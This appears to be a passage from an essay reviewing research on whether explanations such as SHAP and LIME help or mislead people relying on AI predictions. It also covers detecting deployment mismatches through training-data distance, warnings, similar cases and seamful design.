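Like a Q-value, a SHAP value is an accurate number from inside a calculation, and it doesn't show whether the calculation suits the situation. But a SHAP chart labels each bar with the feature it represents, such as temperature or lactate. The clinicians in the study by Watson and colleagues read nearly all their SHAP values correctly, so confusion about the numbers is unlikely to explain any trust they had in the sepsis tool.

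Ehsan and colleagues also measured what participants thought of the robots, not whether they relied on them. The participants couldn't control the robots, so they had no bad advice to accept or reject. The flat-price experiments showed that reported trust can be a poor predictor of behaviour. The study didn't vary whether the robots were in a familiar environment either. It is good evidence that pitfalls exist, but weak evidence about how doctors would respond to a SHAP chart, a LIME explanation or a heat map at a new hospital.

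### Data scientists with SHAP charts

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020), a study of people who build models, comes closer. The researchers gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Five explored it with SHAP. The other six had a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so a person can inspect each curve directly. The researchers had planted several faults in the data and asked questions that should have led the participants to them.

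| Problem | Participants who noticed it |
|---|---|
| Missing ages filled in with the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| The same type of employer listed under several names | 1 of 11 |
| Education recorded in two features | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours cut into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| Twenty errors are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |
| The training data came from 1994 | 10 of 11 |

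The ages are the most telling case because the charts did show that fault. The researchers had changed the age to 38 for a tenth of the people with high incomes. Suppose that 240 of 1,000 people have high incomes, and that 25 people are aged 38, 8 of them with high incomes. The change adds about 24 high earners at that age, so their share rises from 32% (8 of 25) to 65% (32 of 49). The model learns that 38-year-olds are unusually likely to have high incomes, and a plot of age's contribution spikes sharply at 38. Most participants accepted the spike. One SHAP user ran a separate test on the data, found that it agreed with SHAP about age, and concluded "All's good!", but the two were bound to agree because both came from the same faulty data.

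Almost all the participants recognised the only deployment mismatch, which was the age of the training data. But the researchers had asked them directly whether a model trained on 1994 data would work well on current data. The participants needed only the date to answer, and a chart of SHAP values doesn't include it, so the question helped them more than the charts did.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. Some saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. They were less confident that the model was reasonable than people who saw the genuine charts, but rated it about as ready for use. Few in either group mentioned any suspicion. Across the whole survey, about two thirds rated the model ready for deployment, but only 5.6% could accurately describe what the scores on a chart for a single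 prediction meant. More experienced people were less willing to deploy the model, which suggests that training users might help.

Everyone in these two studies had an explanation tool, so the studies can't show that the tools made anyone's judgment worse. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) added a comparison group without one. Of 119 machine-learning practitioners, some worked with ordinary code and no explanations, and others had charts from SHAP or a generalised additive model. Those with the charts spent about a fifth as much time on the task, and their answers about the data and the model were 17% less accurate. The researchers attribute this to satisficing, which means settling for an answer that seems good enough. People get a plausible answer from a SHAP chart straight away, so they stop looking for a better one.

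This experiment supports the pitfalls argument more strongly than the robot study does. The developers of SHAP surely didn't mean to make practitioners careless, and the experiment measured whether participants' answers were correct instead of recording their impressions. It also casts doubt on one proposed remedy. Some participants had interactive tools, including Google's What-if Tool, which lets users change an input and see the effect. Kaur and colleagues had hoped that these tools would encourage careful thought, but participants still gave inaccurate answers and needed more mental effort to reach them. The slider in Liu and colleagues' experiments was similarly disappointing.

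### Correct details about an unfair model

*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) reports a smaller experiment on whether people trust a bad model more when its explanation includes more correct but unhelpful information. "Trust junk" means the parts of an explanation that increase trust without having any meaningful connection with the model. The model in the experiment predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam and that all other law graduates would pass. Because most candidates passed, it was right for 93.7% of them, but predicting a pass for everybody would have been right for 94.8%.

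Each of the 83 participants judged eight candidates with the model's help. One group saw the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note about who had developed the model. A second group also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw all of this plus histograms of the candidate's scores and short profiles of similar candidates.

Participants with the fullest explanation agreed with the model in 82.6% of cases, compared with 69.5% for the other two groups. They followed 89.3% of its errors, compared with 75.3%. Overall agreement rose by a similar amount, so they must also have accepted more of its correct predictions, as people who read written explanations did in some of the earlier experiments. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people reported a possible problem with race or gender, and people in the other groups reported fewer such problems.

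The amount of information may not be the only reason, because Correll and colleagues chose the extra parts to be misleading. For instance, the profiles of similar candidates showed their actual exam results instead of the model's predictions, which helped hide the fact that the model failed every Black man. The experiment therefore resembles a dark pattern at least as much as a pitfall, although a designer could build the same screen in good faith, presumably with the same effect on users.

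The researchers also left out feature-importance scores on purpose, because these would have exposed the model. A SHAP chart would have done so very clearly. Suppose that 10% of candidates are Black, half are men, and race and gender are unrelated. The model then predicts failure for 5% of candidates on average. For a Black man, knowing only his race raises the expected prediction to 50%, knowing only his gender raises it to 10%, and knowing both raises it to 100%. Averaging over the two possible orders gives

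race: ½ × (45 + 90) = +67.5 percentage points

gender: ½ × (5 + 50) = +27.5 percentage points

His grades and test scores would contribute nothing at all. Anyone who looked at this chart could see what was wrong.

So the experiment is more relevant to what attributions leave out, and isn't evidence that they mislead people about a model's reasons. The 90-year-old patient's SHAP chart, for example, was much like the extra details about the law graduates, in that it was correct but didn't help a nurse decide whether the model suited the patient. Nobody has measured whether such a chart would raise acceptance of wrong predictions by a similar amount.

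### Is the concept too broad?

The term covers very different mistakes. *Explainable artificial intelligence approaches for brain-computer interfaces* (2023) describes misreading the weights of brain-signal classifiers as a pitfall. Suppose one sensor records a brain signal plus noise and another records only the same noise. The best classifier subtracts the second reading from the first, so the second sensor gets a large weight even though it records nothing from the brain. A researcher who takes that weight as a sign of brain activity has misunderstood the mathematics, whereas the students who admired the numbers robot were impressed by mathematics they didn't understand, though both mistakes were unintentional.

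A critic can also object that no experiment could count against the concept. If an explanation does harm, it was a pitfall, and if it doesn't, Ehsan and Riedl can point out that a pitfall doesn't guarantee harm. They admit that they can't yet predict when, how or why an explanation will do harm, and they leave a classification of pitfalls to future work.

They reply that people can't reduce a harm without detecting it, and can't detect it without having a concept of it. Similarly, the idea of a side effect is a reason to test every drug for more than its intended effect, even though it doesn't predict which drug will cause a rash. This is a fair defence of the argument as a reason for testing, but it isn't evidence that a particular hospital's SHAP charts do harm. The hospital would need to run experiments on those charts to find out.

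The word "unanticipated" in the definition raises another problem. Suppose a developer knows that SHAP charts don't warn of unfamiliar patients and has read the experiments on overreliance, but includes the charts because customers like them. If doctors then trust the model too much, the developer foresaw the harm without wanting it, so the case doesn't quite fit the definition of a pitfall or a dark pattern. The 2024 version partly closes this gap by saying that the intent behind a dark pattern can also come from bad incentives, such as putting growth ahead of responsibility. As evidence about explanations accumulates, more of their harms will probably be foreseen but not intended.

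### The case for giving up on explanations

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a position paper with nearly 50 authors, draws a more radical conclusion and calls for new research directions in place of current explainable AI. It criticizes explanations that people add to a finished, opaque model to win users' trust, but accepts that the same tools can help with debugging.

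One of its arguments is a dilemma about faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation represents what the model computes. If an explanation matched the model completely, the model would no longer be opaque and wouldn't need explaining. If the match is incomplete, either the explanation is unfaithful or nobody knows how faithful it is.

This argument fits LIME, which explains a model by building a simpler one that approximates it. It fits SHAP less well, because a SHAP value can measure a particular quantity exactly without reproducing the whole model. Unfaithful explanations also aren't the main obstacle to detecting a deployment mismatch, since the 90-year-old patient's SHAP values were already exact.

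Afroogh and colleagues propose, among other things, that qualified experts check a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. Such checks could detect concept drift, which a more faithful explanation could not. But a hospital wouldn't have to remove its explanation charts to carry them out.

### When explanations reduce overreliance

The best evidence against a general pessimism about explanations comes from Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. In a simplified version of this account, let p be the chance, in the user's opinion, that the AI is wrong, b the value of a correct decision and c the cost of checking. If checking always reveals the right answer, it is worthwhile when

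p × b > c

An explanation can therefore reduce overreliance by lowering c.

To test the account, they ran five experiments with 731 people. Most participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the AI's answer, and others also saw its proposed route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the answer was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

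The highlighted route reduced overreliance in large mazes, which were hard to solve alone, but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. Written directions such as "left, up, right" were harder to follow, and people given them accepted more wrong answers in medium and large mazes than people shown the highlighted route. When the researchers coloured the part of the route beyond the wall blue, none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

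People also relied on wrong answers less when the bonus per maze was larger, as the account predicts. With a 20% chance of error, the formula makes checking worth up to 10 cents of effort for a 50-cent bonus, but only up to 0.2 cents for a 1-cent bonus.

These results don't refute Ehsan and Riedl, who claim only that explanations can do harm. They do count against the stronger claim that the mere presence of an explanation raises trust, since the written directions produced about as much overreliance as no explanation. But Vasconcelos and colleagues had deliberately removed features that might raise trust, and participants had practised with feedback on the AI's mistakes, which a busy doctor at a new hospital may not have done.

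### Does an attribution make a mismatch cheap to check?

A person can check an AI's route through a maze without knowing how the AI found it, because the route is right if it reaches the exit without crossing a wall. An attribution doesn't allow this kind of check. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that users can't necessarily tell from a SHAP explanation whether a prediction is true.

Attributions make some faults easy to check, such as the wolf classifier's use of snow or the lactate value recorded in mg/dL, because the chart shows something a person can recognise as absurd.

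Saliency maps, SHAP and LIME don't make it any easier to check the 90-year-old patient's age against the training data, because the nurse still has to look up the age range herself. Checking for concept drift requires waiting for outcomes, and these methods don't shorten the wait.

The chart can still affect the decision through p, the user's estimate of how often the model is wrong. Suppose a correct decision is worth 10 units to a doctor, and checking a prediction takes effort equal to 2 units. At her old hospital the model was wrong in 10% of cases, so checking was worth only 0.1 × 10 = 1 unit, and it made sense to accept the prediction. At the new hospital it is wrong in 40% of cases, so checking is worth 4 units and she should do it. But she will keep accepting predictions as long as she believes the error rate is 10%, and a chart full of sensible medical reasons gives her no cause to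 revise that estimate.

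## What would tell users about a mismatch?

Software can compare each patient directly with the training data, regardless of why the model made its prediction. This comparison can give the doctor at the new hospital a better reason to check the prediction.

### Distance from the training data

For one measurement, the natural scale is the number of standard deviations between the patient's value and the training mean. The Mahalanobis distance, also called the standardised distance, extends this to several measurements at once. Let x be the list of a patient's values, μ the list of training means, and C the covariance matrix, a table of how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together. Then

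d(x) = √[ (x − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μ) ]

If the features are uncorrelated, this is simply the square root of the sum of squared deviations, each measured in standard deviations:

d(x) = √[ Σ ((xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ)² ]

In the sepsis example with two patients, the training patients had a mean age of 50 and a mean lactate of 1.5 mmol/L. Suppose that the standard deviations are 8 years and 1.7 mmol/L and that the two features are uncorrelated. Patient A is 60 and has a lactate of 4.9, so her distance is

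√[ (10/8)² + (3.4/1.7)² ] ≈ 2.4

Patient B is 90 and has a lactate of 2.5, so hers is

√[ (40/8)² + (1/1.7)² ] ≈ 5.0

The model predicts a risk of 31% for both patients, but B is much farther from the training mean than A. If the training values roughly follow a normal distribution, about 6% of training patients are at least as far from the mean as A, and only about three in a million are at least as far as B. A distance threshold of 3 would flag B but not A, and would falsely flag about 1% of patients like those in the training data.

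The distance doesn't depend on the model, so it works just as well for the tree model that treated everyone over 68 alike. If a clerk mistyped a patient's age as 900, that patient's distance would be over 100.

The distance can also detect some unusual combinations of ordinary values. Suppose older patients in the training data tend to have higher lactate, with a correlation of 0.5, and lactate values go up to 6. A 32-year-old and a 68-year-old, each with a lactate of 6, are both within the training range for age and lactate. But the younger patient's distance is 4.9 and the older patient's is 2.9, because high lactate is more unusual in a young patient.

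Some errors make a patient look more ordinary. Suppose the developers trained the model on lactate in mg/dL and the laboratory then switches to mmol/L. Patient A's lactate of 4.9 now appears to be about half a standard deviation below the mean, when it is really two above. Her distance falls from 2.4 to 1.4, so the software would not detect a problem.

Concept drift doesn't affect the distance, because the formula contains no outcomes. If a new treatment halves Patient A's true risk, her distance is still 2.4. Every method that only compares inputs has the same limit.

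### Why many features make it harder

With more features, ordinary patients are also further from the mean. If a model has k features that follow a normal distribution, the squared distance of ordinary patients averages k, with a standard deviation of √(2k). B's age adds 25 to her squared distance, which is far above the average of 2 for a model with two features. If the model had 100 features and she were typical on the other 99, her squared distance would be about 124, and about one ordinary patient in 20 would be at least that far from the mean.

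A separate check on age would still flag her. But if the software checked each of 100 independent features this way, and each check flagged 1% of ordinary patients, the software would flag 63% of them at least once.

The covariance matrix also records only how features vary in pairs, so it can miss a new combination of three. Suppose the features are three chronic conditions that a patient may have. In the training data, a quarter of patients have none of them, and each possible pair, without the third condition, occurs in another quarter. Any two conditions are then uncorrelated, and every patient is at a distance of √3 from the mean. A new patient with all three conditions is at the same distance, although no patient in the training data has all three.

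Images are harder still, because they have many thousands of pixels and a person can't interpret a difference in a single pixel. In *Contrastive Identification of Covariate Shift in Image Data*, Olson, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) therefore measured similarity between images using the internal features of a neural network. They also trained a second network to estimate how much more common each kind of image was in the training data than in the new data. Their software used this estimate to pick out suspicious images, and displayed similar images from the two sets side by side.

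In a test of the software, 60 people had to work out how new photographs of faces differed from the training photographs. Some of the new photographs had features that the training photographs lacked, such as hats or neckties. Of the 60, 58 found the hats, but only 33 found the smiles, 26 the glasses, 15 the facial hair and 9 the neckties. With the best version of the software, 13 of 15 people found the smiles. Depending on the version and the task, participants also named an average of 0.5 to 1.8 changes that weren't real.

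These people were looking for differences, had at least ten minutes for each task and could compare many images, as a monitoring team might. A radiologist with one X-ray would need the software to do the comparison and show a simple warning.

### Do people act on a warning?

A warning is useful only if people treat the flagged prediction differently. DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues tested this in *Warnings and Endorsements*, using experiments that let people adjust an algorithm's predictions. The researchers expected people to adjust predictions by similar amounts for familiar and unfamiliar cases, although unfamiliar cases need larger adjustments.

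Suppose a model's predictions are 10 units too low for familiar cases and 40 units too low for unfamiliar ones. A person who adds 25 units to every prediction will be 15 units off each time. Someone who sees only one kind of case could learn the right adjustment for it.

The first experiment, run online, confirmed this expectation. People who saw a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar cases were 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than people who saw only one kind. Their difficulty was therefore mostly in telling the cases apart, and a warning could help with that.

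In the second experiment, warning people that a case's values were unusual for the training data reduced how far they were from the best prediction by an average of 35%. Telling them that the values were familiar reduced it by 28%, and the two messages together reduced it by 49%. If people in this experiment started with about the same error as those in the first, the two messages would still leave them 24% to 41% further from the best prediction than people who saw only one kind of case.

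In a third experiment, the messages also worked when some values were only slightly outside the training range. This matters because a model trained on patients up to age 70 will be used on many more 72-year-olds than 90-year-olds.

These are better results than any experiment has shown for attributions on unfamiliar inputs. They also fit the flat-price experiments, in which a red message about an unusual number of bathrooms helped people correct the model's inflated prices. People may especially need such help in unusual situations. *Are we more likely to believe AI when it is wrong?*, the IÉSEG business school's summary of a 2026 paper by Domenico di Prisco and Silvia Dello Russo, reports that AI may influence people most in rare circumstances, when its predictions are also more likely to be wrong.

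But the notices about familiar cases could do harm after concept drift. A feverish patient with COVID-19 at Michigan could have had an age, temperature and pulse typical of a patient with bacterial sepsis. Software that labelled her case "familiar" would have encouraged the doctor to accept the alert when fever had become a less reliable sign of sepsis. A hospital that uses such notices should at least word them as statements about the patient's measurements, not about the reliability of the prediction.

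### Showing similar cases from the training data

Software can also show a clinician the training patients who most resemble the current one. For the 90-year-old, the closest matches would be about 70 years old, so the clinician could see the gap without knowing the age range of the training data.

*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) compared this kind of explanation with LIME in an exploratory study of 26 participants, most of whom had considerable experience with machine learning. Half judged whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other half guessed people's professions from online biographies.

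Each participant first judged 16 cases alone and then judged the same cases with a model's predictions. For eight of the cases, they also saw LIME's scores as a bar chart or as highlighted words. For the other eight, they saw the two most similar cases from the training data, each with the model's prediction and the true answer. The researchers chose the cases so that the model was right on 10 of the 16, or 62.5%. The table shows how often the participants were right.

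| Task | Alone | Prediction and LIME | Prediction and similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

When people were shown similar cases, they did better than either they or the model did alone. Copying the true answers of those cases can't explain the improvement, because it would have made people right only 60% to 63% of the time.

The two explanations differed most when the model was wrong. Across both tasks, participants judged 31 of 78 such cases correctly on their own, but only 16 after seeing the model's prediction and LIME's scores. When the explanation showed similar cases instead, the number fell only from 38 to 34.

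Participants found it especially helpful to see that the model had failed on similar cases. Of the 78 wrong predictions shown with two similar cases, 23 came with cases the model had also got wrong both times, and participants gave the right answer on 20 of those. They were right on only 14 of the other 55. The model was never wrong about both similar cases when its current prediction was right, so two failures were a very good warning, but they accompanied fewer than a third of the wrong predictions.

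LIME's scores also contain a possible warning, because a prediction is more doubtful when the evidence for and against it nearly cancels out. But participants rarely noticed this. They mentioned it only twice in cases where the model was wrong and they had been right on their own.

The study has several limits besides its size. Nobody saw the predictions without an explanation, so it can't separate the effect of LIME from the effect of the predictions. The cases also came from the same data sets as the training cases, so none of them came from a new setting. Chen and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which another kind of example-based explanation was less effective than feature scores at helping people decide when to rely on a model.

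Showing users similar training cases could also mislead them after concept drift. The patients who most resembled a feverish patient with COVID-19 might well have had bacterial sepsis, so their outcomes would have made a false alert look more convincing.

### Warning people about the model in general

A hospital without a detector could still teach its staff to be more critical of the model. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested this kind of training with 234 people who had to spot fake hotel reviews. Participants first judged each review without the model's help. They then saw the model's prediction, with the ten words LIME ranked as most important highlighted, and could change their answer.

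After judging ten reviews, 177 participants practised debugging the model on eight more. They corrected the highlights, judged whether the verdict was right and received feedback. The other 57 judged the same eight reviews as before, without feedback. Everyone then judged another ten.

The practice didn't help participants who debugged the model. Their accuracy fell from 67% to 63%, although the model was right on 80% of the reviews both before and after the exercise. When they were wrong at first and the model was right, they switched to its answer 30% of the time, down from 38%. They were also no better at resisting its mistakes, keeping their initially correct answers 61% of the time when the model was wrong, compared with 64% before.

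He and colleagues suggest that the exercise exposed people to the model's weaknesses too early. The model was wrong on half of the debugging reviews, so the exercise made it look much worse than it was. But participants had already underestimated the model before the exercise, guessing that it was right on about 6 reviews in 10. The changes also didn't differ significantly between the debugging groups and the comparison group, so the exercise may not have caused the fall in accuracy. There is also no sign that the exercise taught people to recognise which verdicts were wrong.

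Simple warnings have worked somewhat better. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which people imagined they were clinicians and classified tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI gave wrong advice on every sample with 40% dark cells and correct advice on all the others.

In the first experiment, 175 students were told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, that it was right 80% of the time, or nothing about its accuracy. Students who were told nothing followed its wrong advice more often as the task went on. Those who were told it was wrong 20% of the time didn't, and by the second half of the assisted task they made significantly fewer errors than the uninformed group on samples where the AI was wrong. Vicente and Matute conclude that it is better to emphasise the risk of error than accuracy.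 The "80% correct" group's results fell between those of the other two groups, but didn't differ significantly from either.

A general message about possible errors and biases also helped in the second experiment. In the third, people who got both the message and the AI's advice still made more errors than people who worked without the AI. For these samples, which people could judge well by themselves, removing the AI prevented more errors than warning about it.

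The students who received no information estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, closer to the true 17% than either of the other groups' estimates, but they still followed its wrong advice. Knowing roughly how often a system fails isn't enough if a person doesn't consider that it might be wrong in the current case. An error rate measured in one setting can also be wrong for another. If the developers measured 20% at their own hospital and the true rate at a new one is 40%, telling doctors there that the rate is 20% will make them too confident.

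### Mismatches that no detector can compute

Some mismatches involve facts that aren't in the model's inputs. *The Indispensable Human in the Age of AI*, an article from the operations research society INFORMS, gives the example of a fashion manager who sees a trend on social media that her company's forecasting algorithm has no data on. No calculation on the algorithm's inputs could reveal the trend. The manager can correct for it only if she knows that the algorithm doesn't take social media into account.

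*Seamful XAI* (Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, 2022) offers designers a way to give users this kind of information. It builds on seamful design, which Ehsan and Riedl had recommended as a remedy for explainability pitfalls. An example from earlier work on seamful design is a map of where a building's Wi-Fi is strong or weak, which lets people choose where to sit. In an AI system, a seam is a mismatch between what its makers assumed and the actual conditions where people use it.

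The main example is an invented loan application, based on conversations with loan officers. A bank's software rejects Ahmed, one of its best customers. Nadia, the loan officer, checks the explanation of which features influenced the decision and finds nothing wrong. She doesn't know that when the developers last updated the software in 2020, customers could have only three active loans. In 2021 the rules changed to allow five, and Ahmed has four. If Nadia had known about the outdated limit, she could have requested a manual review.

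The design process that Ehsan and colleagues propose has three steps:

1. The team imagines breakdowns, or ways in which the system could fail its users.
2. For each breakdown, the team asks what it could do to cause that failure on purpose, and at which stage. The stages are data collection, training, testing, data entry in use, use of the output, and updates. The team writes each resulting seam as a contrast between what the designers expected and what could really happen.
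3. The team decides which seams to show. A seam qualifies if it helps users act on the system's advice, gives them grounds to reject it, or lets them adapt it to their own purpose.

In the second step, the team looks for specific ways to cause the breakdown it is worried about. For the sepsis model, the breakdown might be a flood of false alerts, which a team could cause by sending the model many patients who have a fever for reasons other than sepsis. The resulting seam might read: "The model learned what fever means from past patients. A new illness that causes fever could lead to false alerts." A team could have written this without predicting COVID-19, and doctors at Michigan would have known in April 2020 that it applied.

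### What the study of 43 people showed

Ehsan and colleagues tried the process with 43 people, including researchers, product managers, designers, data scientists and five loan officers. In sessions that averaged 65 minutes, participants worked on the loan scenario with a facilitator, who supplied examples of breakdowns and seams. The participants then applied the idea to a system from their own field.

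Together they wrote 85 seams and chose 47 to show to users. Thirty-five of the 47 concerned the stages after deployment. One loan officer wrote that reports from different credit bureaus may conflict, which affects the AI's decision. Another pointed out that updating the model doesn't guarantee that it complies with current policy. Data scientists and managers raised the problems of skewed training data and a model that gives too much weight to the credit score.

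Several of the examples from other fields were deployment mismatches that a chart of attributions can't show. One participant described radiotherapy planning software trained on North American data. Another explained that doctors in South Asia often give higher doses in fewer sessions because of power cuts and machine failures. A doctor who knew where the training data came from would have reason to question the software's plan and could adapt it to local practice.

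The participants were enthusiastic about the process, and only one had known anything about seamful design beforehand. This is reasonable evidence that people can learn to write seams in about an hour. But the study didn't test whether anyone makes better decisions after reading them. No loan officer judged applications with and without the seams, and the study didn't compare the process with another way of listing risks. The researchers also didn't check how many of the 85 seams described real faults. They describe their findings as formative rather than evaluative.

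### The costs of direct warnings

Direct signals also have drawbacks, including false alarms. Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients, 20 of whom are unlike the training data. The model is wrong for 40% of these 20 and for 10% of the others. A detector flags 18 of the unusual patients, but also 49 (5%) of the ordinary ones. Only 27% of its 67 warnings concern unusual patients, and the model is wrong in only about 12 of the 67, or 18%.

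In the earlier example, a correct decision was worth 10 units to the doctor and checking subtracted 2, so checking made sense only if the chance of an error was above 20%. A doctor who knew these figures would reasonably ignore the detector. Suppose its makers raise the threshold so that it catches only 15 of the unusual patients but flags 1% of the ordinary ones. The model's predictions are now wrong in 28% of the flagged cases, so the warnings are worth acting on even though the detector misses more of the unusual patients.

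People may ignore even good warnings. Vicente and Matute cite earlier research in which telling users about a system's errors didn't clearly protect them from following bad advice. A warning printed beside every prediction would probably be easier to ignore than one that appears for one patient in 50, because it looks the same whether or not it applies. Participants in Ehsan and colleagues' study worried about overloading users and treated screen space as scarce.

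Seams also depend on people who know what the system assumes and are willing to disclose it. A hospital can compute a distance itself if it has the training means and covariances, but users usually can't tell from the software that an old lending limit or definition is still in use. Participants in the study expected conflict between product teams and ethics teams over which seams to show. A supplier that wants to sell its software in South Asia may be reluctant to say that all the training data came from North America.

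Regulators can force some disclosure. The FDA, for example, requires the label of the Sepsis ImmunoScore to state that the tool isn't for monitoring treatment. But a label can list only the limits that somebody has thought of, and a doctor has to remember those limits when she uses the tool.

### Which signal for which mismatch

No single signal covers every mismatch, and in some cases an attribution is a useful addition.

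| Mismatch | Signal that can reveal it | What an attribution can add |
|---|---|---|
| A patient unlike the training data | Distance, range check or similar training cases | How far the unusual value moved the prediction |
| A gradual change in the mix of patients | Comparison of many old and new inputs | Which changes affected the predictions, through explanation shift |
| Concept drift | True outcomes, or a disclosed assumption that users know no longer holds | Which features are linked to the errors, once outcomes arrive |
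| A change of units or definitions | Range check, if the values become extreme; otherwise a record of the change | An absurd bar, if the error moves the prediction far enough |
| A new purpose or new users | A statement of what the tool is for and how to read its scores | Nothing |

The distance shows that the 90-year-old patient is unusual, and the chart shows how much that affects the model's prediction. Her age contributes 16 points, which is 8 more than the most any training patient would get, and those extra 8 come from a part of the model that nobody has checked. A doctor could reasonably read her result as 23% plus another 8 points that are guesswork.

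A short bar wouldn't have been reassuring, however, because the tree model gives her age the same score as a 70-year-old's. The software should therefore issue the warning regardless of the bar's length.

Attributions can also make a seam more useful. Participants in the study by Ehsan and colleagues wanted to know how much each seam affected the system's decisions. In Ahmed's case, a SHAP chart might include a bar showing that his four active loans counted against him. Nadia had no reason to question it when she first saw the explanation. A note beside the bar saying that the limit is now five would let her see that the old rule had probably counted against him, and by how much.
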